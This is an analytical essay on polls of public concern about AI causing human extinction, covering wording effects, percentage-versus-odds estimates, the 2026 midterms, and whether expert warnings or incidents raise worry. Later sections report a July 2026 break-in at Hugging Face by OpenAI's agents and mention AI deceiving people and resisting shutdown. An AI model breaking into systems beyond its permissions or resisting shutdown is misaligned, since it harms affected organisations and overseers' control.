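| Date | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | US adults (YouGov) | How concerned are you that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth"? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 US adults (MarketingProfs) | The same | 36% |
| March 2025 | US adults (YouGov) | The same | 37% |
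| June 2025 | 1,112 US adults (YouGov) | The same | 43% (16% very concerned) |
| October 2025 | US adults (Yahoo and YouGov) | How likely is AI to destroy humanity someday? | 53% likely |
| October 2025 | US adults (Future of Life Institute) | How likely is advanced AI to "cause significant harm to humanity if developed without proper safeguards"? | About half very likely |
| February–March 2026 | US adults (YouGov) | How concerned are you that "a technology will cause the end of the human race on Earth"? | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
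| May–June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters (The Argument) | How likely is humanity to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults (Politico) | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 US adults (Quinnipiac University) | How concerned are you that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival"? | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |
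| 24–27 September 2026 | The same | Which concerns you more, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming it? | 52% people, 33% agents |
| 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 US adults (The Pulse of NH) | How high is the risk of "human extinction due to the growth of AI"? | 33% high |
| 3–6 November 2026 | 1,800 Russian adults (Komsomolskaya Pravda) | Are fears that AI could escape human control justified or exaggerated? | 59% justified, 31% exaggerated |

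Three of the American polls took place within about a month, too short a time for opinion to swing from 17% to 73% and back to 33%. The Quinnipiac question is the easiest to agree with, because it asks whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand might still be very concerned, since the outcome would be so bad. YouGov's question has the same ambiguity, because respondents may mean that extinction is likely or only that it would be terrible.

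Politico's poll can support very different headlines. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. A headline saying that about one in six thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity would have been just as accurate. People may also disagree about what "moderate" means, because many would call a 1% risk of extinction enormous even though a 1% risk of losing a suitcase is small.

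Both polls asked what was likely, but Yahoo found 53% and The Argument 27%. "Destroy humanity" may suggest a ruined civilisation as well as a dead species, and "someday" sets no time limit. The polls also sampled different groups. Warnings about AI grew louder between the two polls, which makes the lower figure in 2026 harder to explain by anything except the wording or the sample.

The Future of Life Institute's question is about AI without proper safeguards, so a person who expects companies to have those safeguards can still agree that AI without them would be very harmful. The institute also reports that people who know more about AI are more likely to see its risks as a good reason not to develop it. But its knowledge test included whether AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, and anyone who believes these claims already has a reason to worry.

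YouGov found that 41% were concerned about "a technology" ending humanity, about the same as the 43% who had been concerned about AI eight months earlier. The first figure should be well above the second, because technology includes nuclear weapons as well as AI. People probably respond to whatever the words bring to mind, and "technology" brings to mind phones more readily than missiles. The people who offered more for flight insurance against terrorism alone than for insurance against all causes made a similar mistake.

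Listing possible causes of extinction can raise the number of people who mention AI. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) instead asked 1,452 British adults to name the most likely causes in their own words, which shows what is already on people's minds. The paper notes that whether to use free recall or ratings depends on what a researcher wants to know. Limiting how many causes people can pick from a list can also reduce the number who mention AI. When YouGov let people in several Western countries pick three likely causes of extinction from a list, only 9% to 16% in each country included robots or AI.

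The Russian question is about control, and people can think a fear is justified without sharing it. The share of Russians who thought the fears were justified rose with age, from 49% of those under 30 to 68% of those over 60. In the ABC poll, younger Americans were more negative, with 65% of those under 30 calling AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. The questions differ, but the results suggest that American patterns may not hold elsewhere.

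People who fear the same outcome may disagree about the cause. More Americans worry about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own, and CBS News found the same in September 2026. Quinnipiac's 73% therefore includes people who are thinking of a terrorist or an army using AI, so it doesn't measure how many people expect machines to turn on humanity.

Sampling may also affect the results, though less than wording does. YouGov recruits people who volunteer for online surveys, and they probably use the internet more than average. If heavy users of AI are still the most worried, YouGov's figures are too high. The ABC poll used a panel that Ipsos recruits by random sampling, so its 33% is less likely to be inflated in this way.

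### Two per cent or one in thirty million

Unlike these polls, a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament asked people for a percentage. The 912 respondents were college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States, according to Bridget Williams, writing with the institute. Their median estimate was a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, close to the 3% from the tournament's experts.

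In a follow-up survey, the institute showed participants from the same sample ten events with known odds, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then estimated the chance of extinction by filling in the X in "1-in-X".

| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
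|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Through AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The two estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, 2% and 1 in 30 million, differ by a factor of 600,000. With eight billion people alive, the higher estimate implies an expected 160 million deaths and the lower about 270. A government would treat AI as an emergency if it trusted the higher estimate, but would put other problems first if it trusted the lower one.

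The institute changed several things at once. Participants wrote odds instead of a percentage, and they had just read examples, many of them of very unlikely events. The examples may have acted as anchors, pulling answers towards the numbers participants had just seen. They also implied that the researchers saw extinction as the same sort of event as a lightning strike. Finally, participants were answering for a second time, and some may have taken the new question as a sign that their first answer was too high.

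The percentage question is also biased, because people usually answer in whole numbers, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1%. To express 1 in 30 million as a percentage, a participant would have had to write 0.0000033%, which few people would think of doing. Someone who thinks human extinction from AI is possible but extremely unlikely may therefore write 1% or 2%.

Studies of how people read numbers suggest that the format alone has some effect. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally find a "5% chance" less risky than "1 in 20". A person expressing the same amount of worry would therefore give a lower probability in odds than in percentages. This effect is in the right direction but seems far too weak to explain a ratio of 600,000.

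An experiment with four groups could separate format from examples:

- percentages without examples
- percentages with the same examples, so that lightning appears as 0.0003%
- odds without examples
- odds with the examples

If the two groups that saw examples gave tiny answers and the other two did not, anchoring would be the main cause. If both groups that wrote odds gave tiny answers, the main cause would be the format. A fifth group could see only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five, to test whether examples can also raise estimates.

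Even that would not show which answer is closer to what people believe or to the truth, or how experts would respond. The way a question is asked affects experts' answers too. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers asked some AI specialists for the year by which a milestone had, for instance, a 50% chance of having happened, and asked others for its probability by a given year. The two logically equivalent versions produced different forecasts for every milestone, so the researchers averaged them. Averaging would not settle the college graduates' estimates, because the result depends heavily on the type of average. The ordinary average of 2% and 1 in 30 million is about 1%, while the geometric mean, which suits numbers of such different sizes, is about 1 in 39,000.

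The relative estimates, however, were similar under both methods. Participants thought extinction from any cause was 2.5 times as likely as extinction through AI when they wrote percentages, and twice as likely when they wrote odds. They seem to have had a fairly stable sense of which event was more likely, but not of how likely either was.

### Worry without priority

In The Argument's poll, 27% of registered voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

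These three numbers show how little the belief affects the ranking. If 27% think extinction likely and 25% do so without ranking AI, only about 2% of voters do both. Among those who think extinction likely, the share who rank AI is

2 / 27 ≈ 7%

and among everyone else it is

(6 − 2) / (100 − 27) ≈ 5%

Because of rounding, the first figure could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. Even at 11%, about nine in ten people who expect AI to wipe out humanity would think at least two other issues matter more.

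Voters can have sensible reasons for this, such as expecting extinction in two hundred years or doubting that any politician can prevent it. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, offers a simpler explanation, that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. Either explanation would fit the rankings that Coleman and colleagues collected, in which extinction came sixth out of eight issues.

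### The 2026 midterm elections

*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports results from an NBC News exit poll for the US congressional elections of 3 November 2026. In the poll, 23% of voters called "AI and data centers" crucial to their vote and 33% called them a major factor, for a total of 56%. More voters rated government corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%), the war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%) as crucial or major.

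The figure is hard to interpret because the question asked about AI and data centres together. Voters could answer "crucial" because they feared extinction, or because they did not want a data centre near their homes, even if they had no opinion about AI. The 56% alone does not show how many had AI itself in mind. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) presents the result as showing that data centres were a top issue for most voters. A campaigner against superintelligence could leave out data centres and claim that the same majority considered AI crucial.

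Other evidence suggests data centres, especially their cost, account for much of it. A national survey by TrueDot.ai in late October asked registered voters what worried them about data centres. Higher electricity bills came first, at 23%, ahead of harms from AI at 15%. If the voters who gave NBC's strongest answer had similar reasons, AI's harms would have been the main concern for only 3% or 4% of the electorate. That estimate is probably too low, because NBC named AI in its question. But the harms would also include lost jobs and other things far short of catastrophe.

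Voters also favoured restricting data centres in 46 of 47 local ballot measures, and the restricting side won 73% of the total vote. Wording made a difference here too, with restrictions averaging 76% where the ballot mentioned data centres by name and 64% where it did not. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found large majorities of voters against building one in their own community, including, according to Lundry, 62% of Republicans. People can see a data centre and read an electricity bill, but with extinction there is nothing local to vote against.

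TrueDot also ran an experiment on how pollsters measure an issue's importance to voters. It asked a random half of its 1,952 respondents how much the candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked the original question only if they said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33% said data centres had influenced their vote. OpenAI, which needs data centres, paid for the survey and might have welcomed a low figure, but random assignment makes the 24-point gap itself hard to dismiss.

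NBC's question resembled the version that produced the higher figure. When TrueDot asked for the single most important issue, 3% chose data centres. People seem willing to say that almost any issue matters to them when they don't have to choose only one.

### Beliefs, moods or both

Some answers seem to reflect people's general opinion of AI more than a forecast. In the ABC poll, 33% of Americans saw a high risk of extinction and 34% saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, though many people already use it for such tasks. In June 2025, 48% told YouGov they had used AI to look up the answer to a question. People who dislike AI probably rate its benefits lower and its dangers higher without considering each one separately. CBS News likewise found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways.

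The public's general mood about AI may also explain some of the change in concern over time. The share of Americans who told YouGov that AI would be bad for society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, while concern about extinction rose from 36% to 43%.

People's loose use of "likely" inflates the numbers further. In YouGov's April 2023 survey, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25% thought the same of an alien invasion. One in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes of extinction the survey listed. Some respondents to online surveys also click answers without reading the questions. Such carelessness doesn't depend on party, which might help explain why the most extreme answer in Politico's poll was equally common on the left and the right.

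But general dislike of AI cannot explain all of these results. If it did, people would have rated every danger as high, yet in the ABC poll more than twice as many people gave that rating to hacking (73%) as to extinction. Concern about extinction also fell by ten points between 2023 and the end of 2024, while Pew's measure of general unease hardly moved. Some related opinions also vary little with how the question is presented. In April 2023, YouGov found 58% support for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development when it gave no background, 61% when it gave the supporters' arguments, and 60% when it gave the arguments of both sides.

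Many people seem to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe and that the possibility deserves some attention. Few have worked out how likely it is, so the strength of their answers probably depends on their mood and the pollster's response scale. A change in answers to the same question over several years, or a comparison between two dangers in one survey, is therefore better evidence than any single percentage.

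Beliefs held this loosely can change quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the 89 people who answered both surveys at the Harvard event gave higher estimates of the risk after one talk and discussion, and that those who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. The respondents had chosen to attend, and Nate Soares, one of the study's two authors, co-wrote the book under discussion, so the size of the change may not generalize to other people.

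Salience can also change quickly. Jain compares AI to abortion. Overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights across the United States, was unpopular in advance, but it was hard to tell from polls how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it in 2022. The comparison overstates AI's potential as a political issue, because voters had argued about abortion for decades and knew which party to blame. In the ABC poll, 49% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI.

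## Expert warnings and observed incidents as causes of concern

Opinions about AI catastrophe can change within months, but polls rarely show why. Campaigners and researchers usually attribute these changes to either expert warnings or alarming incidents. The evidence so far suggests that warnings alone can make people see AI as a possible cause of catastrophe, but raise worry only a little. An incident may persuade some people whom warnings don't, but national poll results barely changed after the best-known incident, in July 2026.

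### How a danger becomes louder or quieter

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The radiation probably killed nobody, yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, led to stricter rules and increased opposition to nuclear power. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why an event that experts consider minor can have such large effects. They borrowed an idea from communications theory, that anyone who passes on a message can make it stronger or weaker.

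The process starts with a signal, a piece of information about a danger, which passes through "amplification stations" such as scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaign groups and friends. Each station picks out part of the message, interprets it and sends on a new version. Experts can be the first to do this. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical in both pesticides and leaded petrol. The agency concentrated on food and groundwater, which the public was worried about, although it knew that petrol fumes were also a significant source of exposure. As a result, journalists and politicians heard about the food and water but not the air.

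Small changes compound as a story passes from person to person. If each of eight people makes it 10% more alarming before passing it on, the last version is 1.1^8 ≈ 2.1 times as alarming as the first, whereas if each makes it 10% milder, the last version is 0.9^8 ≈ 0.43 times as alarming. Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave the first person in each chain balanced information and had each participant pass a message to the next. The messages became more negative as they travelled, especially on topics that people dread. Showing people the original information again did not correct the bias.

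Kasperson and colleagues also argue that people treat an event as a clue to what may happen next, which they call its signal value. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people understand trains. A small accident with an unfamiliar technology can cause much more if people take it as a sign that nobody is in control. The first two columns of the table come from their list of such events, and the third adds possible counterparts in AI.

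| Event | What people may conclude | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists report that chemicals are depleting the ozone layer | A new and possibly catastrophic risk exists | The extinction statement of 2023 |
| Officials resign "in conscience" | Managers are hiding the risks | A researcher leaves an AI company in protest |
| Waste spreads beyond a hazardous site | Managers are not in control | AI agents escape from a test |
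| Scientists dispute a study | Experts do not understand the hazard | Hinton and LeCun disagree about extinction |

The effects can then spread to people who had nothing to do with the event. In the 1980s Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but then people around the world ate over 25% less of the cheese, whoever had made it. An accident at one AI company could damage its competitors in the same way.

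Experts, journalists and others who pass on information about a danger can also make it seem smaller, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. Their examples include radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, which kill many people but caused relatively little public concern. No AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no victims to count, and nobody can tell whether experts and journalists have amplified or attenuated the danger.

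The framework is better for describing a case afterwards than for predicting one. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledge this and call the framework a first step towards a theory. They also deny that there is a "true" risk for society to distort, which is somewhat at odds with their interest in events that experts rate as minor.

### The jump in late 2014

Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, applied the framework to AI. They analysed Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to find out when people began to associate AI with risk, which risks they meant and where the idea came from. People mostly meant existential risks, which became a popular topic on Twitter after the fourth quarter of 2014. Neri and Cozman traced the change to public statements by experts and concluded that experts, rather than actual disasters, had so far shaped perceptions of AI risk.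 They also looked at secondary effects, such as new research institutes and a White House policy initiative.

The timing is consistent with expert warnings having raised concern. In December 2014, the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reported Hawking's warning and quoted Elon Musk's description of AI as "our biggest existential threat". But the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) attributed the media excitement to Nick Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* as well as to Hawking and Musk. It is hard to tell how much each contributed, because the two warnings and the book appeared within a few months of each other and Musk had recommended the book on Twitter in August.

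An earlier warning seems to have had little effect. The University of Cambridge (2014) announced in May that Hawking, the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell had called for more research on the possible risks of AI. BioEdge's *What's the big deal with artificial intelligence?* remarked of their newspaper article that "Nobody seemed too concerned." If this one website's impression is right, a warning from famous scientists was not enough by itself to raise concern. Hawking's fame cannot explain why the later warning had more effect, since he was involved both times. Repetition might explain it, because Kasperson and colleagues expect heavy coverage to raise concern whatever its content.

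Coverage of AI had also been growing for years. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million *New York Times* articles published since 1986. They found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots and paid three people to label each one. The share of articles mentioning AI rose sharply from late 2009, five years before the jump on Twitter. Among those articles, the share that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. However, there were only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, and a mention counted even if only one labeller marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong.

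The 2014 warnings may therefore have sped up a change that was already under way. A stronger test would compare many weeks that had warnings with similar weeks that had none. Neri and Cozman note that showing how the idea spread would take a network analysis, which they did not do. Twitter users are also not a random sample of the public, and someone who posts about a danger may be mocking it.

The study gives good evidence that a danger can become a public topic without a disaster. It cannot show that experts matter more than disasters, because no AI disaster between 2007 and 2018 was comparable to the catastrophe people were discussing.

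Some of the people treated as experts were not experts on AI. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, describes those who warned about AI between 2014 and 2018 as prestigious intellectuals, scientists and entrepreneurs whose knowledge of AI was questionable. He traces their influence into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI researchers say about risks from AI*, complains about the media's focus on Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates and points readers to AI researchers who shared some of their concerns. Laypeople may not have distinguished between a brilliant physicist and a specialist in machine learning.

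### Warnings since 2023

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the one-sentence extinction statement on 30 May 2023. Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,407 Americans on 2 and 3 June and estimated that 59% of American adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It also repeated a question from its April survey about how much people worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. The share who did not worry at all had fallen from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried "a fair amount" had risen from 21% to 24%.

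Rethink Priorities summarised the change with a measure called the probability of superiority:

P(June answer higher) + ½ × P(answers equal)

A random person in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than a random person in April, with ties split evenly, where 50% would mean no difference. The question was about daily life, so it could have missed a rise in fear of extinction, and many people had probably not heard of the statement within four days. But the survey shows that people can easily agree that a danger deserves global priority while hardly worrying about it. About 68% worried only a little or not at all.

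Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked at online searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the extinction statement and the open letter calling for a pause. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news spread that a teenager, Adam Raine, had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. People can be afraid without searching for "AI extinction", but the data suggest that the warnings led few people to look for more information.

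In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed it. Unlike the 2023 statement, it demanded a specific policy and lacked the signatures of the heads of the leading AI companies. Its effect on public concern can't be isolated using YouGov's extinction question, because the nearest polls before and after it, in June 2025 and September 2026, are more than a year apart.

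The warnings of September 2026 came from inside the industry. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that a researcher at Anthropic publicly quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and that his colleague Evan Hubinger echoed the warning. Major AI companies also called for slower development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news of those calls, 55% thought slowing down would be good, and 13% thought it would be bad. The warnings reached the public, but people who already wanted AI to slow down may have paid more attention to them.

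### Consensus, disagreement and numbers

Research on climate change suggests that telling people what experts agree on raises their concern slightly. In 2024 Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues published an experiment with more than 10,000 people in 27 countries. Those who read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change gave higher estimates of the consensus and became slightly more convinced and more worried, but their support for public action did not increase.

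AI researchers have no comparable consensus, and what they seem to agree on depends on the question asked. In Field's survey, 78% of experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* suggests that they mostly aren't, based on the survey in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. Both results can be right, so each side can quote a real survey and accuse the other of misrepresenting the field.

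In an early dispute of this kind, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni used his own survey in 2016 to argue that experts did not consider superintelligence a threat, and criticised Bostrom for relying on other surveys. A reply in MIT Technology Review, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that Bostrom's book was influential because it explained the danger, and that Etzioni had not addressed this explanation. Experts who think superintelligence is decades away can still differ on whether it would be dangerous.

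The extinction statement avoided this problem by not giving a probability. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both call reducing it a global priority. This made it easier to collect signatures, but the signatures are weak evidence of how large experts think the risk is.

When experts do give numbers, disagreement can lower their credibility. Michael Smithson, a psychologist who studied such cases in the 1990s, found that people prefer sources who agree on a vague estimate to sources who contradict each other with precise ones. By this logic, a panel that puts the risk "between 0 and 10%" should seem more credible than one expert who says 0% and another who says 10%. But a joint range could mislead people if it hides that the experts disagree about how AI works.

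Kasperson and colleagues expect a dispute among experts to increase concern about a danger that people already fear, because people conclude that nobody understands it. A dispute may reduce concern among people who aren't afraid yet. Kahan's work on how people recognise experts suggests that people may believe whichever expert shares their values.

Speakers seem to lose little trust by admitting uncertainty. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments, one of them conducted on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range around a figure reduced people's trust in the figure and its source only slightly, while a vague verbal admission of uncertainty reduced it more. The experiments mostly concerned facts such as unemployment, for which statisticians can calculate a range, whereas a range for the probability of extinction would only summarise people's judgements.

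Reports about the public's own estimates can mislead too. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in June 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, the estimated average answer was 26%, the median 15% and the most common answer about 1%. A newspaper could accurately report any of these figures. Rethink Priorities recommends showing how the answers are distributed, and warns that many of the people campaigners address probably start out thinking extinction is very unlikely.

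### One evening at Harvard

People usually get warnings from short headlines, which had only a small effect in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi. A Harvard event on 11 March 2026 tested a much longer warning. Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

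*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the views of 89 people, out of about 180 who attended, who answered a survey both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference. That assumption, and their choice to attend, may explain why their estimates started so high.

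The rise in the median exaggerates how much people changed. Respondents chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each. The median moved up one range, which counts as 20 percentage points, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 respondents did not change their answer. The table shows who did, leaving out the only person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

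| Knowledge of the subject | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 gave a higher estimate and 6 a lower one. Kestin and Soares compared how well two hypotheses explain this split. Under one, each change had a 29 in 35 chance of being upward, the proportion they observed. Under the other, upward and downward changes were equally likely. The ratio is

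(29/35)^29 × (6/35)^6 / (1/2)^35 ≈ 3,734

so the observed split was about 3,734 times as probable under the first hypothesis. This flatters the first hypothesis, which takes its probability from the data, but chance remains a very poor explanation.

The calculation does not show why people changed their estimates. Some may have felt pressure to give higher answers after a talk about extinction, even though the survey was anonymous. Nobody surveyed a similar group who had not attended the talk, or asked the audience again a month later. The two self-described experts who lowered their estimates might have found Kestin's counterarguments convincing, but two people are too few to tell.

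The audience also rated the extinction statement before and after the event. Agreement had little room to rise and went from 93% to 96%, but strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. In other surveys, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement in July 2023, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. The most cautious reading of the study is that an hour of argument can move interested newcomers by about ten percentage points on the same evening.

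### The case for needing an event

Trippenbach and colleagues think warnings about extinction are a poor way to mobilise people. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay little attention to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. In a test of messages with 1,063 people, extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people.

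The researchers work for campaign and policy groups that want stronger rules and take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to play down the risk. Their explanations are less certain than their result. The claim that reminders of death make people defensive comes from terror management theory, but 21 laboratories repeated one of the theory's classic experiments and could not reproduce the effect. The message test also predates the incidents of 2026.

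Nuclear war is an awkward case for Trippenbach and colleagues' argument, because the 1983 television film *The Day After* made viewers more concerned about a nuclear war that had never happened. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many people could still remember the bombed cities of the Second World War. There has been no comparable AI disaster. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, people need to see a smaller version of a catastrophe before a warning about it feels real.

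The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied what happens when a disaster does occur. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or at least suggestive of greater harm. It affects a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. Such an event can make a neglected problem urgent and give campaigners evidence they had lacked. The *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, for example, broke a long deadlock in Congress over who should pay for oil spills.

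Birkland found that not all disasters have this effect, even when they cause great damage. Earthquakes led to more discussion of prevention in Congress than hurricanes did, partly because seismologists and engineers had organised and had proposals ready. A focusing event therefore needs people who can explain it and say what to do next. In Kasperson's framework, these people would be amplification stations.

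The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was sudden and suggested that worse could happen, but in other ways it was a weak focusing event. It killed nobody and left no physical damage to film. According to The Straits Times, neither company noticed at first. The public had to rely on the companies and outside investigators to explain what had happened.

### What the focus groups heard

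*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the American message-testing firm Engagious, describes an unplanned comparison between warnings and this incident. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they listen. Engagious held one round on 28 and 29 July and another on 13 and 20 August, testing conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

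In the first round, Engagious used a script that gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By the second round, much more was public about the break-in, and Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of it. The new version persuaded both liberals and conservatives. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

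Engagious concluded that it needed an example of actual harm to make catastrophic risks plausible. That may be correct, but the firm also changed other parts of the script. It acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the complaint that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. Either change, or three more weeks of news, could have made participants more receptive.

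The groups were also small by design, though Engagious's summary doesn't give their size, and the firm did not assign people to the two scripts at random. It was looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, and it judged the opposing, optimistic script weak. The summary doesn't name a sponsor, so readers can't tell whether the client had an interest in that result.

An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning people to one of four scripts:

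- the company heads' warnings
- the incident
- both
- neither

It would need many more people than a focus group. To detect a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of people who are worried, with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% threshold, the number needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

Four such groups would require more than 6,000 people, and reliable results for liberals and conservatives separately would require about twice as many.

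The first round also suggested that fear of catastrophe matters less for policy than campaigners assume. Participants supported all six measures that Engagious described, including government tests of AI systems and a way to switch them off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Conservatives were wary of "more regulation" in general but more receptive to specific measures. For these groups, an incident could make the danger more believable without adding much support for the measures.

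### Polls before and after the break-in

If the incident frightened the country, national polls should show it. Birnbaum, in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, reports a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, and Quinnipiac repeated the question in late September. Reuters and Ipsos asked a different question in August and September.

| Question | Earlier results | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
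| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% |

The September Reuters/Ipsos poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August margin was the same, the margin for the difference is √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points, so the 3-point rise could be chance. A bigger problem is that Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in in mid-July, so the August poll was not a true baseline. The comparison mainly covers the weeks when investigators published their reports, the Anthropic researcher resigned and the companies called for a slowdown, so it is a better test of those warnings than of the incident. It shows at most a small effect.

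Quinnipiac's two polls of 2026 do fall on either side of the incident. The March poll had a margin of 3.3 points, and with a similar margin in September, the 95% range for the change is

−2 ± √(3.3² + 3.3²) ≈ −6.7 to +2.7

A large rise between March and September is therefore unlikely. Something else could have reassured people at the same time and hidden the incident's effect, but there is no obvious candidate. The share had already risen by 11 points in the year before March, without any comparable incident. Over the same period, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose by 14 points to 70%, which suggests that ordinary economic worries caused much of the 11-point rise.

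Neither question measures fear of catastrophe. A person might decide after the break-in that AI could end humanity and still expect it to be useful at work. Quinnipiac's question about human survival, on which 73% expressed concern, comes closer to measuring that fear, but one result cannot show a change. YouGov's extinction question had shown a sharp rise in concern among liberals by September 2026, but there are too few readings to tell whether the rise came before or after July.

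Many people may also have missed the news. If three in ten Americans had heard of the break-in and it made ten percentage points more of them see AI as harmful, the national figure would rise by

0.3 × 10 = 3 points

which a poll of this size could easily miss. Engagious's participants reacted strongly because someone told them the story from beginning to end. The focus groups and the polls can therefore both be right. An incident may persuade people who hear a clear account of it and still have little effect on the country.

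### Messengers whom few people trust

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much", and 3% had a lot. This could explain why the company heads' warnings did not persuade the conservatives Engagious studied. Kasperson and colleagues likewise expected people to find independent scientists or a group of Nobel laureates more credible than a press release from the nuclear industry.

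But distrust can also make people more afraid. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, argues that distrust of institutions and their managers plays an important part in amplifying risk. Someone who thinks Altman is dishonest may dismiss his warning and still worry that a dishonest man controls a dangerous technology. The Quinnipiac figures imply that many people hold both views. If 73% are concerned about human survival and 74% distrust company leaders, the overlap must be at least

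73 + 74 − 100 = 47%

of all Americans. Concern about AI clearly does not depend on trusting the people who build it.

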